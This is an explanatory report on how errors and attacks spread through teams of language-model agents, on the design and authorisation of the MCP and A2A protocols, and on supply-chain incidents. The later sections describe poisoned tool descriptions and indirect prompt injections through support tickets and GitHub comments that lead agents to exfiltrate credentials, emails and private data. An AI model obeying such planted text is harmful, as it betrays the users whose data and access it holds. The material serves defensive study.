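Xie and colleagues then ask whether a very small error will grow. When every s is close to zero, 1 − sᵢ(t) is almost 1, and the expression in square brackets is almost β times the sum of aᵢⱼsⱼ(t), because the chance of picking up the claim twice in one round is negligible. If s(t) now stands for the whole list of adoption probabilities, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged, the rule becomes:

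s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]s(t)

Applying this rule repeatedly multiplies the error by roughly 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round. The spectral radius ρ(A) is the largest absolute value among A's eigenvalues and measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. The error grows if this multiplier is greater than 1, that is, if **βρ(A) > δ**.

This condition is similar to the one in *Agent Smith*. Both compare how fast carriers create new carriers with how fast they recover. In *Agent Smith*, random pairing gives each carrier a 50% chance per round to pass the image on, so its condition has a factor of ½ where Xie and colleagues have ρ(A).

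### A mesh and a chain, worked through

Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to tests with five agents over five rounds.

| Topology | ρ(A) | β | δ | Coverage at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Full mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

If one of the five agents in the mesh has adopted a false claim, coverage is 20%. In the next round, that agent still holds the claim with probability 0.975, and each of the other four adopts it with probability 0.37. The expected coverage is then (0.975 + 4 × 0.37)/5, or about 49%.

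After that, each of the four can pick up the claim from any of the other agents, including those that have only just adopted it. Their chance of adopting it rises from 37% to about 73%, which brings coverage to about 78%. After one more round, coverage reaches about 92%. Growth slows because few agents remain to persuade.

In this mesh βρ(A) is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, about 59 times δ. To make a small error fade without changing δ, the operator would have to reduce β to about 0.6%. Raising δ alone could not do it, because even if every agent dropped the claim after one round, δ would be 1, still less than 1.48, and the agents would pick the claim up from each other again.

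The condition βρ(A) > δ is misleading for a one-way chain. Each agent reads only the one before it, so multiplying by A moves an error one place along. In a chain of five, five multiplications move any error off the end. All the eigenvalues of A are therefore zero, so ρ(A) is zero and βρ(A) cannot exceed δ, however large β is.

Yet the error reached 92% of the agents in the chain. Even if each agent hands over its work only once, the claim reaches the fifth agent with probability 0.92⁴, or about 72%. The condition detects feedback, where a tiny error can build up as agents pass a claim around in loops. An error can still reach the end of a chain, which has no loops, with little loss of strength.

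An operator who relied on the condition alone would therefore consider every one-way pipeline safe. Xie and colleagues describe the ratio βρ(A)/δ as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

### Six frameworks with a planted error

The researchers then tested six widely used frameworks. LangChain and MetaGPT served as chains, LangGraph and CrewAI as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL as meshes, each with three or four agents. In each framework, they added a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source to the first agent's standing instructions.

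In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the error in every run. In LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did. In the chains, the error moved forward one agent at a time. In the stars, the share of agents with the error jumped once the central agent had adopted it, and in the meshes the error reached every agent within three steps. Some teams had reviewers, but they didn't reliably stop the error from spreading.

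In the two star-shaped systems, CrewAI and LangGraph, an error spread much further from the hub than from a worker. Xie and colleagues found that an error planted in the hub reached 100% of the agents in both systems, while one planted in a worker reached an average of 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. One agent in a team of four is 25% of the team, so in many runs the error apparently failed to register even in the worker where it began. In LangGraph, a worker acts only when the supervisor calls on it.

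These results, like those of Huang and colleagues, show that a star or hierarchy limits the spread of a worker's mistakes far better than the spread of the central agent's mistakes.

Later corrections also left more contaminated work to find and redo, which is almost true by definition. When the researchers stepped in at the second step of a workflow, an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work had built up, compared with 2.9 at the fourth step and 3.9 at the sixth. The measure does not show whether late corrections are more likely to fail.

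Planting an error in an agent's standing instructions is a severe test, because agents are supposed to follow those instructions. In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims from outside as ordinary messages. A bare false claim corrupted the final result in at most about 12% of runs in every setting except MetaGPT on mathematical tasks, where the rate was 46.7%.

When the same kind of claim appeared authoritative, it succeeded in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% of runs in CrewAI. LangGraph has a star topology like CrewAI's, but the claim succeeded there in every run, so the details of how a framework routes and reuses messages must matter as well as its topology.

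### Tracing claims back to their source

Xie and colleagues designed a defence that leaves the team's topology unchanged. It intercepts each message, divides it into separate claims, and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Supported claims go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the defence returns the message to its author for correction, along with the evidence. The record also includes each claim's source, so an investigator can trace an error back to the agent that introduced it.

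Many claims are neither supported nor contradicted. The fastest mode lets these through and labels them as uncertain. The balanced mode checks only those from influential agents, and the strict mode checks all of them.

The researchers tested the defence on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. They counted how often the final result was free of the planted claim, and how often it was also usable.

| Defence | Free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per safe result | Seconds per safe result |
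|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Claim tracing, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Claim tracing, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Claim tracing, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |
| Guard that blocks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Guard that restricts routing | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |

The last two defences often kept the false claim out by preventing the team from finishing, while blocking single claims let the work continue. A further test showed that blocking was essential. When the system identified suspect claims but could not block them, 3.1% of results were free of infection, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

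Claim tracing prevented final infection in at least 89% of runs on average in each mode, but it was less effective against some attacks. On LangGraph, the fastest mode stopped only 58.3% of attacks that were made to look authoritative. The averages also include bare false claims, which usually failed without any defence. Excluding these claims lowers the fastest mode's average to about 86%.

An undefended run in the further test used about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds, so the strict mode needed nearly eight times as many tokens and five times as long.

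The tests also gave the defence two advantages that it might lack elsewhere. The researchers had built a knowledge base for it to check claims against, and their attackers did not adapt to the defence. A company could build a similar knowledge base for its own supplier records, but few reference works could settle every claim in an open-ended task. Every message also has to pass through the defence. A single operator can arrange this, but if a supplier's agents exchange messages among themselves, the invoice company can check only what reaches its own side.

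### The attacker and the agents it misleads

Removing the agent that introduced a false conclusion may not stop it from spreading. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attack agents, which an attacker controls directly, from infected agents, which answered correctly at first but have since accepted a false conclusion from others.

In one experiment, researchers let attack agents spread their message for one round and then compared two responses. One dealt only with the attackers, and the other dealt with the infected agents too. After three rounds, the share of agents giving harmful or wrong output was higher under the first response than under the second, by 30 percentage points in attacks through tools and 11 points in attacks through memory. Under the first response, the share rose between the first and third rounds because the infected agents were now spreading the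 message themselves.

The defence, INFA-Guard, replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of an agent it considers sound. It keeps an infected agent but has a language model correct its reply. Both measures leave the team's connections in place. A trained detector identifies attackers and infected agents by how each agent's messages change from round to round. It also uses the fact that an infected agent must have picked up the false conclusion from a neighbour. If an agent seems infected but all its neighbours look healthy, the detector has probably misjudged either the agent or one of its neighbours.

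In teams of agents running on GPT-4o-mini, the defence reduced the share of agents giving harmful or wrong output from 67.5% to 2.1% in attacks through tools and from 38.3% to 6.1% in attacks through memory. It did less well against misleading prompts on a test of common-sense questions, where the share fell from 59.3% to 23.3%.

INFA-Guard needs labelled training examples and at least one round of messages before it can act. It also needs a complete map of which agents influence which, and permission to replace agents. The operator of a closed team has both. If the attacker is another company's agent, the operator can usually only disconnect it and clean up the operator's own agents, so the finding about infected agents is especially relevant in that case.

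### How far the epidemic comparison holds

The comparison with disease explains why a team of agents can fail even though only one agent received the bad input directly, but it has several weaknesses as a way to predict how real systems behave.

Most of the networks were tiny. In a mesh of three agents, a single message exposes everyone, so "complete infection" is a much smaller event than it sounds. Zhou and colleagues tested a 50-agent team without a defence, and the share of agents giving harmful or wrong output rose only from 13.3% in the first round to 17.3% in the third. The attacks and connections differed, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but they show that near-total spread isn't inevitable. The million agents in *Agent Smith* don't contradict this, because they all ran on the same model and the researchers had designed the image to work on any of them.

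Researchers also planted the errors, choosing claims that agents would find plausible and putting them where the effect could be measured. These tests show what happens after an error gets in, but not how often teams of agents produce such errors by themselves. The values for the mesh and the chain come from an even more artificial test, in which the "error" was a random codeword that made no claim about the task, so agents had no factual reason to reject it.

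In that test, the fitted curve for the mesh typically missed the measured coverage by about 4 percentage points. This is limited evidence for the model, because the researchers fitted two parameters to only four measurements. When they applied the model to records of their real attacks, it typically missed by about 17 points.

Another problem is the assumption that β and δ are constant. Xie and colleagues intended β to describe how susceptible the agents are and A to describe how they are connected. If the two were separate, similar agents should have a similar β in any topology, but the fitted values range from 0.37 in the mesh to 0.92 in the chain. Their attack experiment also shows that the way someone presents a claim can change how often it succeeds, from almost never to almost always. β therefore depends on both the claim and the team, so an operator can't look it up in advance.

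Agents also differ from patients because they can check what they receive. The invoice assistant can compare a new account number with the supplier register, and a coding agent can run the code. Huang and colleagues found that exposure to an obvious error can even make a team more careful, an effect the epidemic model does not account for.

But checks are less independent than they are in the model, because agents that run on the same LLM tend to miss the same errors. An agent may also receive a claim from three other agents and count it as three confirmations, although all three got it from the same source.

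Finally, these experiments were short, lasting from a few rounds to a few dozen, and none followed an error that stayed in a shared memory for weeks before another agent used it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorted 116 papers by the part of the system they studied and the time an attack took to develop. Of 144 classifications, only nine concerned attacks that build up across sessions or lie dormant in the interaction between agents, in the wider ecosystem or in its governance. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested for slow attacks of any kind.

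## Protocols that connect agents to outside tools and other agents, from November 2024

The agent teams in these experiments mostly ran inside one program, whose developer controlled both ends of every connection. Agents with different owners need a common way to exchange messages, and researchers first tried to provide one in the 1990s. KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) came from a research programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, followed with FIPA-ACL in 1997.

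Both languages gave each message a standard label for the kind of act, such as asking, informing or requesting, and standard fields for the sender, the receiver, and the language and vocabulary of the content. The receiving program looked up the label and ran the code its programmers had written for that case. An "inform" message might add a fact to a database, but it could not change the rules for paying invoices unless a programmer had written code for that.

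FIPA-ACL also defined its labels by what the sender believed and intended, so an agent was supposed to "inform" others only of things it believed. Critics objected that nobody outside a program can check what it believes, so a message could follow the format and still be a lie.

A language model can read a message's content as free text, so an agent can handle messages its developers never planned for. This makes it much easier to connect software written by strangers, but the label no longer limits what a message can do. A supplier's agent could send a well-formed message, correctly labelled as data, containing an instruction to skip the purchase order check, and the invoice assistant might comply.

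Two newer protocols now handle most connections between agents and outside tools or other agents. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to link agents to tools and data, and Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to link agents to each other.

### How MCP brings a tool into the context

MCP involves three kinds of software. The host is the application that runs the model, such as the invoice assistant. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the same machine or over the internet. For each server, the host creates a client, a connector that communicates only with that server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the host decides which connections to allow, handles the user's consent and assembles the context.

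Suppose the assistant connects to the outside service that checks bank accounts. The assistant's client sends the service a `tools/list` request. The service returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema (a formal list of the tool's inputs). The host adds these to the model's context. When the model outputs a call, the client sends it as a `tools/call` request, and the host adds the service's response to the context.

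Several safeguards in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) are recommendations ("should") rather than requirements ("must"). The document recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that the client show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. A server may change its list of tools, and it should notify clients that have subscribed to such changes.

A server can also attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves, for example that it only reads data. Clients must treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. But the model needs some description of a tool to use it, so text written by the server's author still enters the model's context.

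MCP's designers wanted to keep servers apart, so the full conversation stays with the host and each server receives only the information it needs. This limits what a server can read, but not what its text can influence once that text is in the shared context. In a post on annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) described risk as a property of the whole session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. MCP leaves context management to each application.

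### How MCP authorises a call

Authorisation is optional in MCP. Web-based servers that support it should use OAuth 2.1, which lets people give one application access to their account in another without sharing a password. In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) follows a desktop assistant that has to fetch a board presentation from a company file store it has never used before.

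The assistant's client first sends its request without a credential. The file store rejects the request and replies with a link to a document naming the authorisation server it trusts, the system that issues permissions. The client identifies itself to that server, and the user logs in and approves the request. The authorisation server then issues an access token, a string of characters that the client attaches to every later request.

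Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to say which server a token is for, and requires servers to reject tokens issued for a different server. This prevents a dishonest server from using the token elsewhere. The token's scopes limit which actions it permits. If the assistant has permission to read files and tries to delete one, the file store should refuse and name the missing scope. The client can then request that scope, which is called step-up authorisation.

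If the file store needs data from another service, it must obtain a separate credential. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it from passing on the assistant's token. If it did, every later service in the chain could reuse that token.

The user consents once, but the agent may still be acting on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the user did not foresee. Dissanayaka writes that OAuth can show that a grant is valid but "does not tell you the agent should have wanted it". If hostile text causes the agent to request a confidential file that its token covers, the file store has no basis for refusing the request.

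### What changed in MCP

The first version had no standard way to authorise a call. The March 2025 version added the OAuth 2.1 rules, and the June version let servers ask users for additional information. In November 2025, the maintainers tightened the rules for PKCE, a check that stops a thief from using an intercepted authorisation code. Clients must now confirm that the authorisation server supports PKCE before they proceed. Since July 2026, clients must also check which authorisation server sent an approval if the server identifies itself. Without this check, a hostile server could collect codes that an honest one issued.

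The July 2026 version also removed sessions. Previously, a client and server began with a handshake, and the server could keep information about the client between requests. Now every request includes the protocol version and client details, so any copy of the server can answer it. If a server must keep track of something between requests, such as a half-finished batch of payments, it gives the model an identifier called a handle, which the model includes in later calls.

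Model Context Protocol (2026) describes handles as better than hidden session data because the model can see a handle and pass it between tools. However, tracking state then depends partly on the model copying a string correctly, in a context that may contain hostile text. Servers that identify their callers should therefore check on every call whether the caller is allowed to use the handle.

### How A2A hands over a task

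A tool in MCP performs a defined function, while an agent reached through A2A plans its own work. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats each agent as opaque, so other agents cannot access its memory, tools or internal state. This lets companies cooperate without revealing how their systems work, but it also limits what they can check about each other's systems.

An agent that offers services publishes an agent card, a file listing its name, the tasks it can perform, its web addresses and its login requirements. Other agents can find the card at a fixed path on the owner's web domain, look it up in a catalogue, or get its address from their settings. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that a model may read the card's list of tasks and examples when deciding where to send work, so the card is partly an advertisement.

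To start work, the client agent sends a message containing text, files or structured data. The remote agent either answers directly or opens a task with its own identifier. Ghumare lists the possible states:

- **Active:** submitted or working.
- **Interrupted:** waiting for more input or for authorisation.
- **Finished:** completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

A ninth state, "unspecified", is a technical placeholder. A finished task accepts no more messages. Its results are called artifacts and may be documents, images or data.

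The client sees little beyond these states, messages and artifacts. "Completed" means that the remote agent has reported the work finished, but the work may still be wrong. The client can request the task's message history, but the remote server may return fewer messages than requested. A2A also gives the invoice company a standard way to ask the supplier's agent to cancel a task, but does not guarantee that the cancellation will succeed.

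The client agent sends credentials in the header of each web request, separately from the agents' messages, and Red Hat (2025) notes that it has to obtain them outside the protocol. AGNTCY, a project that builds infrastructure for agents, states in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) that version 1.0 of the protocol requires an authorisation check on every operation, so knowing a task's identifier should not be enough to read the task.

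If a remote agent discovers partway through a task that it needs a credential or a person's approval, it marks the task as waiting for authorisation. If the client is working for another agent, it can pass the request up the chain. In the second part of his guide, Ghumare warns that every agent in the chain could read a credential sent back down it, so the credential should go directly to the agent that needs it. Marking a task as waiting does not authorise anything, and an agent must not assume that a credential given during one interruption also covers later messages.

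### What changed in A2A

Version 0.3, in July 2025, moved the card to a new path and added a field for digital signatures. Version 1.0, in March 2026, specified how to sign a card and check the signature. It also let one card list several addresses and protocol versions, and let clients list their own tasks.

Without a signature check, an attacker could copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address. A valid signature shows that the card hasn't changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. The client's operator still has to decide whether to trust that key's holder.

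Version 1.0 was incompatible with the message formats of version 0.3, and the official JavaScript tools did not fully support it until four months after its release. Some developers therefore offer both versions. If a client does not specify a version, the server has to default to 0.3.

### One invoice payment through both protocols

When the $4,400 invoice arrives, the assistant negotiates with the supplier's agent over A2A, seeking a 2% discount for paying within ten days. It then uses MCP to check the account and pay. In this example, the company's bank offers payments through an MCP server.

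| Step | What crosses a trust boundary | What the protocol covers |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the supplier's agent card | Supplier's text, in | Format; the signature, if the card has one |
| It asks for the discount | Company's text and an access credential, out | The supplier's server checks the caller's access |
| The supplier's agent consults its own tools | Company's text may travel further | Nothing in A2A |
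| A revised invoice for $4,312 comes back | Supplier's text, in | Format and task state |
| The assistant lists the tools of the checking service and the bank | Text from both, in | Format |
| A finance officer approves access to both | The officer's authority, to the assistant, as two tokens | Each token names one server and a set of scopes |
| The assistant submits the account details for checking | Company's text and a token, out | The service must check that the token is meant for it |
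| The checking service queries bank records | Company's text and the service's own credential, onward | The service may not forward the company's token |
| The service reports a match | The service's text, in | Format |
| The assistant orders the payment | Payment details and the payment token, out | The bank checks the token; confirmation by a person is recommended |
| The bank confirms | The bank's text, in | Format |

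Outside text enters the assistant's context five times. If a fraudster takes over the supplier's agent and puts a different account number on the revised invoice, the card's signature is still valid because the card has not changed. The task is marked as completed, the tokens are valid, and the payment request has the right format. The checking service may catch the fraud if the account is in another name, but that depends on the quality of the service, not on MCP. The company can also compare the account with its own supplier register, but it would have to write that rule itself.

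### Adoption and governance

On 28 July 2026, MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits, and said the Python and TypeScript kits had each passed a billion downloads in total. These figures show heavy use by developers, but they don't measure how many agents or companies use MCP, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

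Support for A2A grew from more than 50 organisations in April 2025 to more than 150 a year later, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). An organisation can support A2A without using it, but some products do use it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes how Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, uses A2A to hand long-running tasks to agents inside apps. Tencent is connecting WeChat to such assistants so that users can ask them to send messages and start calls.

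Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, in June 2025. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded under the Linux Foundation. On 17 August 2026, A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which by then had 247 member organisations (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026).

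This arrangement stops a single company from changing the rules to suit its own products, which matters to members who compete with each other. But the foundation governs only the specifications, so it can't inspect or disconnect a supplier's agent that uses them. A network can therefore still be fully open by the three tests even though one body maintains its protocols.

### What registries do

An agent has to find a service before connecting to it, and it can look in a registry, which is a searchable list of agents or tools. The registry's operator can decide what to admit, check who published each entry and remove bad ones. An open network has few other places where someone can screen agents and tools before the first contact.

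A2A permits registries but does not define a standard one. Ghumare wrote that, as of September 2026, companies with many agents had to build or buy their own registries. A2A also has no common vocabulary for the tasks on agent cards, so two agents may describe the same service differently. A model or a hand-written table then has to match requests to agents. A draft standard, specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, would let each web domain publish one catalogue of all its MCP servers and A2A agents for registries to collect.

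Lane (2026) built a directory of agent cards and reported in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* that most of the cards published under that name did not follow the protocol. A registry can detect a malformed card automatically, but checking whether an agent does its advertised job well is much harder. A listing may look like a recommendation even if it proves only who published the agent.

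### The case for shared protocols

Without a common protocol, developers have to connect each pair of systems separately. If ten assistants each need the same twenty services, that takes 200 connections. With a shared protocol, it takes 30 implementations, one for each assistant and each service. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that engineers in supply chains and finance had to write custom code for each pair of agents and start again with every new vendor.

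The argument for a shared protocol is about safety as well as commerce. Each of those 200 connections would handle credentials in its own way, probably with its own mistakes. If they share a protocol, specialists can examine one design, and every system that adopts the next version gets the correction. For example, the rule against token passthrough now applies to every MCP server, so developers don't each have to think of it themselves.

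Shared formats also let an operator add checks in one place. A company can route all its agents' tool calls through a gateway, a program that inspects and controls traffic. Since July 2026, MCP requests sent over the web have had to include the operation and the tool's name in their headers, so a gateway can block a tool without reading the whole message. The gateway could also keep a single log of outside calls, but it can only block or log calls that pass through it.

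Making connection easy also adds risk because it encourages people to connect more tools. An assistant that reads confidential records, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out has everything an attacker needs to steal data. Such combinations existed before MCP, but a user can now assemble one from several servers without writing any code.

Corrections also spread slowly. MCP's maintainers keep deprecated features working for at least twelve months, which gives developers time to adapt but leaves older designs in use.

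### What a valid message leaves open

Systems that follow these protocols exchange messages in a known format. If the operators use encryption, tokens and signatures correctly, a system can also verify that a message came from a particular server or key-holder and that nobody altered it on the way. Without these guarantees, an impostor could take over a conversation.

The owner of a tool or agent writes its description, and these protocols do not require anyone to check the description against what the software does. In one kind of attack, the description itself contains hostile instructions. Names are also unreliable, since two MCP servers may both offer a tool called `search` and may use the same server name.

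The protocols also do not verify that the other party is competent or honest. An authenticated agent can still misread a request or put its owner's interests ahead of the client's. FIPA-ACL at least required agents to assert only what they believed, although nobody could enforce this. Under MCP and A2A, honesty depends on contracts, reputation and whatever checks each side makes.

Finally, authority does not necessarily shrink as agents pass it on, and in MCP it may even grow during a task. A client that asks for an additional scope should also request the scopes it already had, so that it does not lose them. An assistant that needed to read one record in the morning and make one payment at noon may therefore still have a token that allows both at the end of the day.

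MCP forbids a service from forwarding a token to another service, but does not require the next credential to give narrower access. The checking service might have permission to verify one account but use a credential that gives access to every account at the bank. In A2A, the supplier's agent can hand part of the work to a third agent without the invoice company knowing. Proposed identity and delegation schemes, including a draft posted at the internet standards body IETF (2026), would build on existing standards to identify agents and authorise what they do.

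## Failures that begin in someone else's tool or data, 2025 and 2026

When the invoice company connects the outside account-checking service, it starts to depend on software that other people write, distribute and change. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this a supply-chain problem and say that public registries list tens of thousands of MCP servers.

Developers usually test a model before release with a fixed set of instructions, tools and documents. Once an agent uses outside components, faults can begin in at least five places that these tests do not cover.

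| Where the fault begins | What could happen to the invoice assistant | Why testing the model alone misses it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's description | The checking service's description tells the model to include supplier records in every request | The testers never had that description |
| The tool's output | The service returns a bank record in which a fraudster has written instructions | The text arrives only while the assistant is working |
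| A later update | A new version of the service starts sending the company's data to someone else | The version in use is no longer the one that passed |
| The server's code | The service lets a caller reach systems that should be off limits | The fault is in another program, and the model's call may look normal |
| The registry | The company installs a counterfeit of the service | Someone chooses the package before the model runs |

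Testing the whole system, including its tools, would catch more of these faults. But Chen and colleagues argue that no limited set of tests can rule out unsafe behaviour when an agent meets new inputs and tool combinations.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that an attacker could use a tool's description to steal a user's data. Its researchers built what looked like a simple calculator and connected it to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Instructions hidden in the description made the agent read private credentials from the user's computer and send them to the tool along with the numbers.

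Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window showed the tool's name and a shortened version of its inputs. It left out the tool's description and the stolen credentials, so the user thought they were only approving a request to add numbers.

In another demonstration, a poisoned tool's description contained instructions about a trusted email tool from a different server. The agent then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. All the connected tools share one context, so the attack would have worked even if the agent had refused every call to the poisoned tool.

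In a third demonstration, involving WhatsApp messages, the tool's description was harmless when the user approved it but later became malicious. An application can guard against this by keeping a fingerprint of the approved description and asking for approval again if the text changes, but the user still has to be able to read the new text and recognise the problem.

Invariant Labs sold security products for agents, and these demonstrations had no real victims. *MCPTox*, a benchmark from later in 2025, tested the same weakness more widely by adding poisoned descriptions to tools from 45 real MCP servers and trying them on 20 models. The most susceptible, OpenAI's o1-mini, followed the hostile instructions in 72.8% of cases. Newer models may do much better, but the invoice company could not tell from a low benchmark rate whether the service it is about to connect is poisoned.

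### Honest tools that return hostile text

A tool can also pass on an attack even when its owner has done nothing wrong. Willison, in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, discusses a demonstration against the MCP server of Atlassian, whose software many companies use to manage support requests. An outsider submits a support ticket containing hostile instructions. When an employee asks an agent to handle the ticket, the agent follows those instructions with the employee's permissions. It may then copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

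This is the indirect prompt injection that Greshake and colleagues described in 2023, but the agent now has an employee's access to company systems. Everyone's login is valid, the outsider is allowed to submit tickets, and the employee is allowed to read the internal data. Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted text and an outgoing channel the "lethal trifecta".

Invariant Labs had demonstrated a similar attack in May 2025 using GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. A hostile comment in a public project led an agent to publish information from the same user's private projects. GitHub could not fix this by correcting its server's code, because the server was supposed to return comments.

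### A package that changed after people trusted it

The best-known malicious MCP package in real use was postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery company. A developer with no connection to Postmark had published it on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software.

Fifteen versions of an MCP server package for email worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 began secretly copying every outgoing email to the developer. The security company Koi Security discovered this in September 2025. CloudSEK, another security company, describes the package as the first confirmed malicious MCP server outside a laboratory.

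Even thorough testing of the earlier versions would have found nothing, because the malicious code had not been added yet. The attack also didn't need to deceive the model. The agent called the right tool with the right text and the email reached the right person, so the agent's log would have looked normal. A company could notice the theft only by inspecting the new version's code or monitoring where the server sent data.

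The developer removed the package from npm after the discovery. This prevented new installations but did not delete the copies already installed. Each user had to find out about the problem and remove the package themselves.

More experienced criminals have since started using MCP to reach developers. In February 2026, according to UpGuard, researchers found that SmartLoader, a malware operation that used to target people downloading pirated software, was doing so. The malware stole saved browser passwords, cloud login tokens and the keys developers use to log in to servers.

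Few registries seem to check packages carefully before listing them. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that the security company OX Security got a test package into nine of 11 MCP registries. The package ran only harmless commands, so a stricter registry might also have accepted it, but an attacker could have got a malicious package listed the same way. Registries of downloadable skills for OpenClaw, the personal agent, have had similar problems.

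### The same flaw at five unrelated organisations

Some server owners mean no harm but write unsafe code. In 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported the same type of flaw in MCP servers from Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. All five have fixed it, according to Stanciuc's October report, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (2026).

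The flaw is server-side request forgery, in which a server accepts a web address, or part of one, and fetches it without properly checking where it leads. Suppose the account-checking service can fetch a letter from a supplier's website. If an attacker gets the invoice assistant to pass on a different address, the service may instead fetch a page from its own internal network, which the attacker could not reach directly. On some cloud systems, an internal address will return credentials.

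Google's flaw was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases and other services. The Toolbox checked the inputs it received, but if a site it contacted redirected it, it followed the redirect without checking the new destination. Google's entry in MITRE's public register of software flaws, *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), covers versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 under the number CVE-2026-14540. It lists "a malicious data-driven prompt" as one way to trigger the flaw and credits Mohiuddin with finding it. Google's fix checks the destination and lets operators list which network addresses to allow or block.

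Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10, or high. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, repeats this rating, but NVD had not made its own assessment. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-14540* gives 6.1 on an older version of the scale and an estimated 0.1% chance that anyone would exploit the flaw within 30 days. When Google published the entry at the end of July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

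At JPMorgan, the flaw was in an open-source server for searching documentation. One of the server's two page-fetching tools accepted only approved websites, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the adaptation introduced the flaw. Mohiuddin rated the flaw as medium severity.

Weaviate fixed its software by restricting one module to Google's own addresses. The French server, which gives agents access to the national open-data platform, had been fetching addresses that came with outside data. Google's advisory independently confirms the part about Google, but many details about the other organisations come from Mohiuddin.

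He also said, either to Stanciuc's publication, The Next Web, or in his own update, that five US federal MCP servers still had open findings in early October. One of the servers handles claims for the Department of Veterans Affairs. An open finding is a reported weakness that the operator has not yet resolved, and it does not imply that anyone has broken in.

### A flaw of agent protocols, or an old web flaw?

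Mohiuddin argued in May 2026 that the problem was structural. He predicted that if it was, teams with no shared code or owner would keep making the same mistake, and he sees the five fixes as confirmation.

He explained the mechanism in June in a draft for the IETF, which lists him as Syed. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) argues that a server trusts the agent's application to send safe inputs, although those inputs come from a model that outsiders can influence. The NSA, an American intelligence agency, wrote in May 2026 that MCP had spread faster than its security model had developed, and that its flexible, underspecified design left developers unsure how to use it safely.

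Others see little that is new. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* describes request forgery in MCP servers as one of several "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging". The blog post *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026) says web developers have been testing for it for years. Request forgery was used in the 2019 theft of data on about 100 million customers and applicants from the American bank Capital One.

Mohiuddin's prediction cannot settle which view is right, because an old and common mistake would also appear in the work of unrelated teams. He was also looking for this flaw, and five examples do not show how many servers did not have it. The JPMorgan case fits the second view better. Its developers had protected one tool but not the other, and the Amazon project shows that MCP did not require anyone to build the server that way. Google, JPMorgan and the others could also fix their servers without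 waiting for a change to MCP.

But agents make the old flaw easier to reach. A company can usually protect an internal web service by accepting requests only from its own staff and software. With MCP, a request from the company's own agent, with a valid token, may still contain an address that a stranger put in an email. Checking the sender doesn't help, so the server has to check the address.

That check is easy to get wrong. A fix to one MCP server for open-data websites already blocked certain addresses, but in July 2026 GitLab's *CVE-2026-53509* (2026) listed a way around it. Syed's draft recommends checking the destination when the server connects, because an address can lead somewhere safe during an earlier check and somewhere else a moment later. It also recommends limiting the server's network access so that a missed check does less damage.

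The disagreement is partly about who should do this work. MCP's rules on tokens are binding, so the draft's claim that MCP has no binding security requirements is too strong. The specification has also included a general instruction for servers to validate tool inputs, but this leaves each developer to work out which web addresses are safe. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July 2026 version leaves even more of the enforcement to developers.

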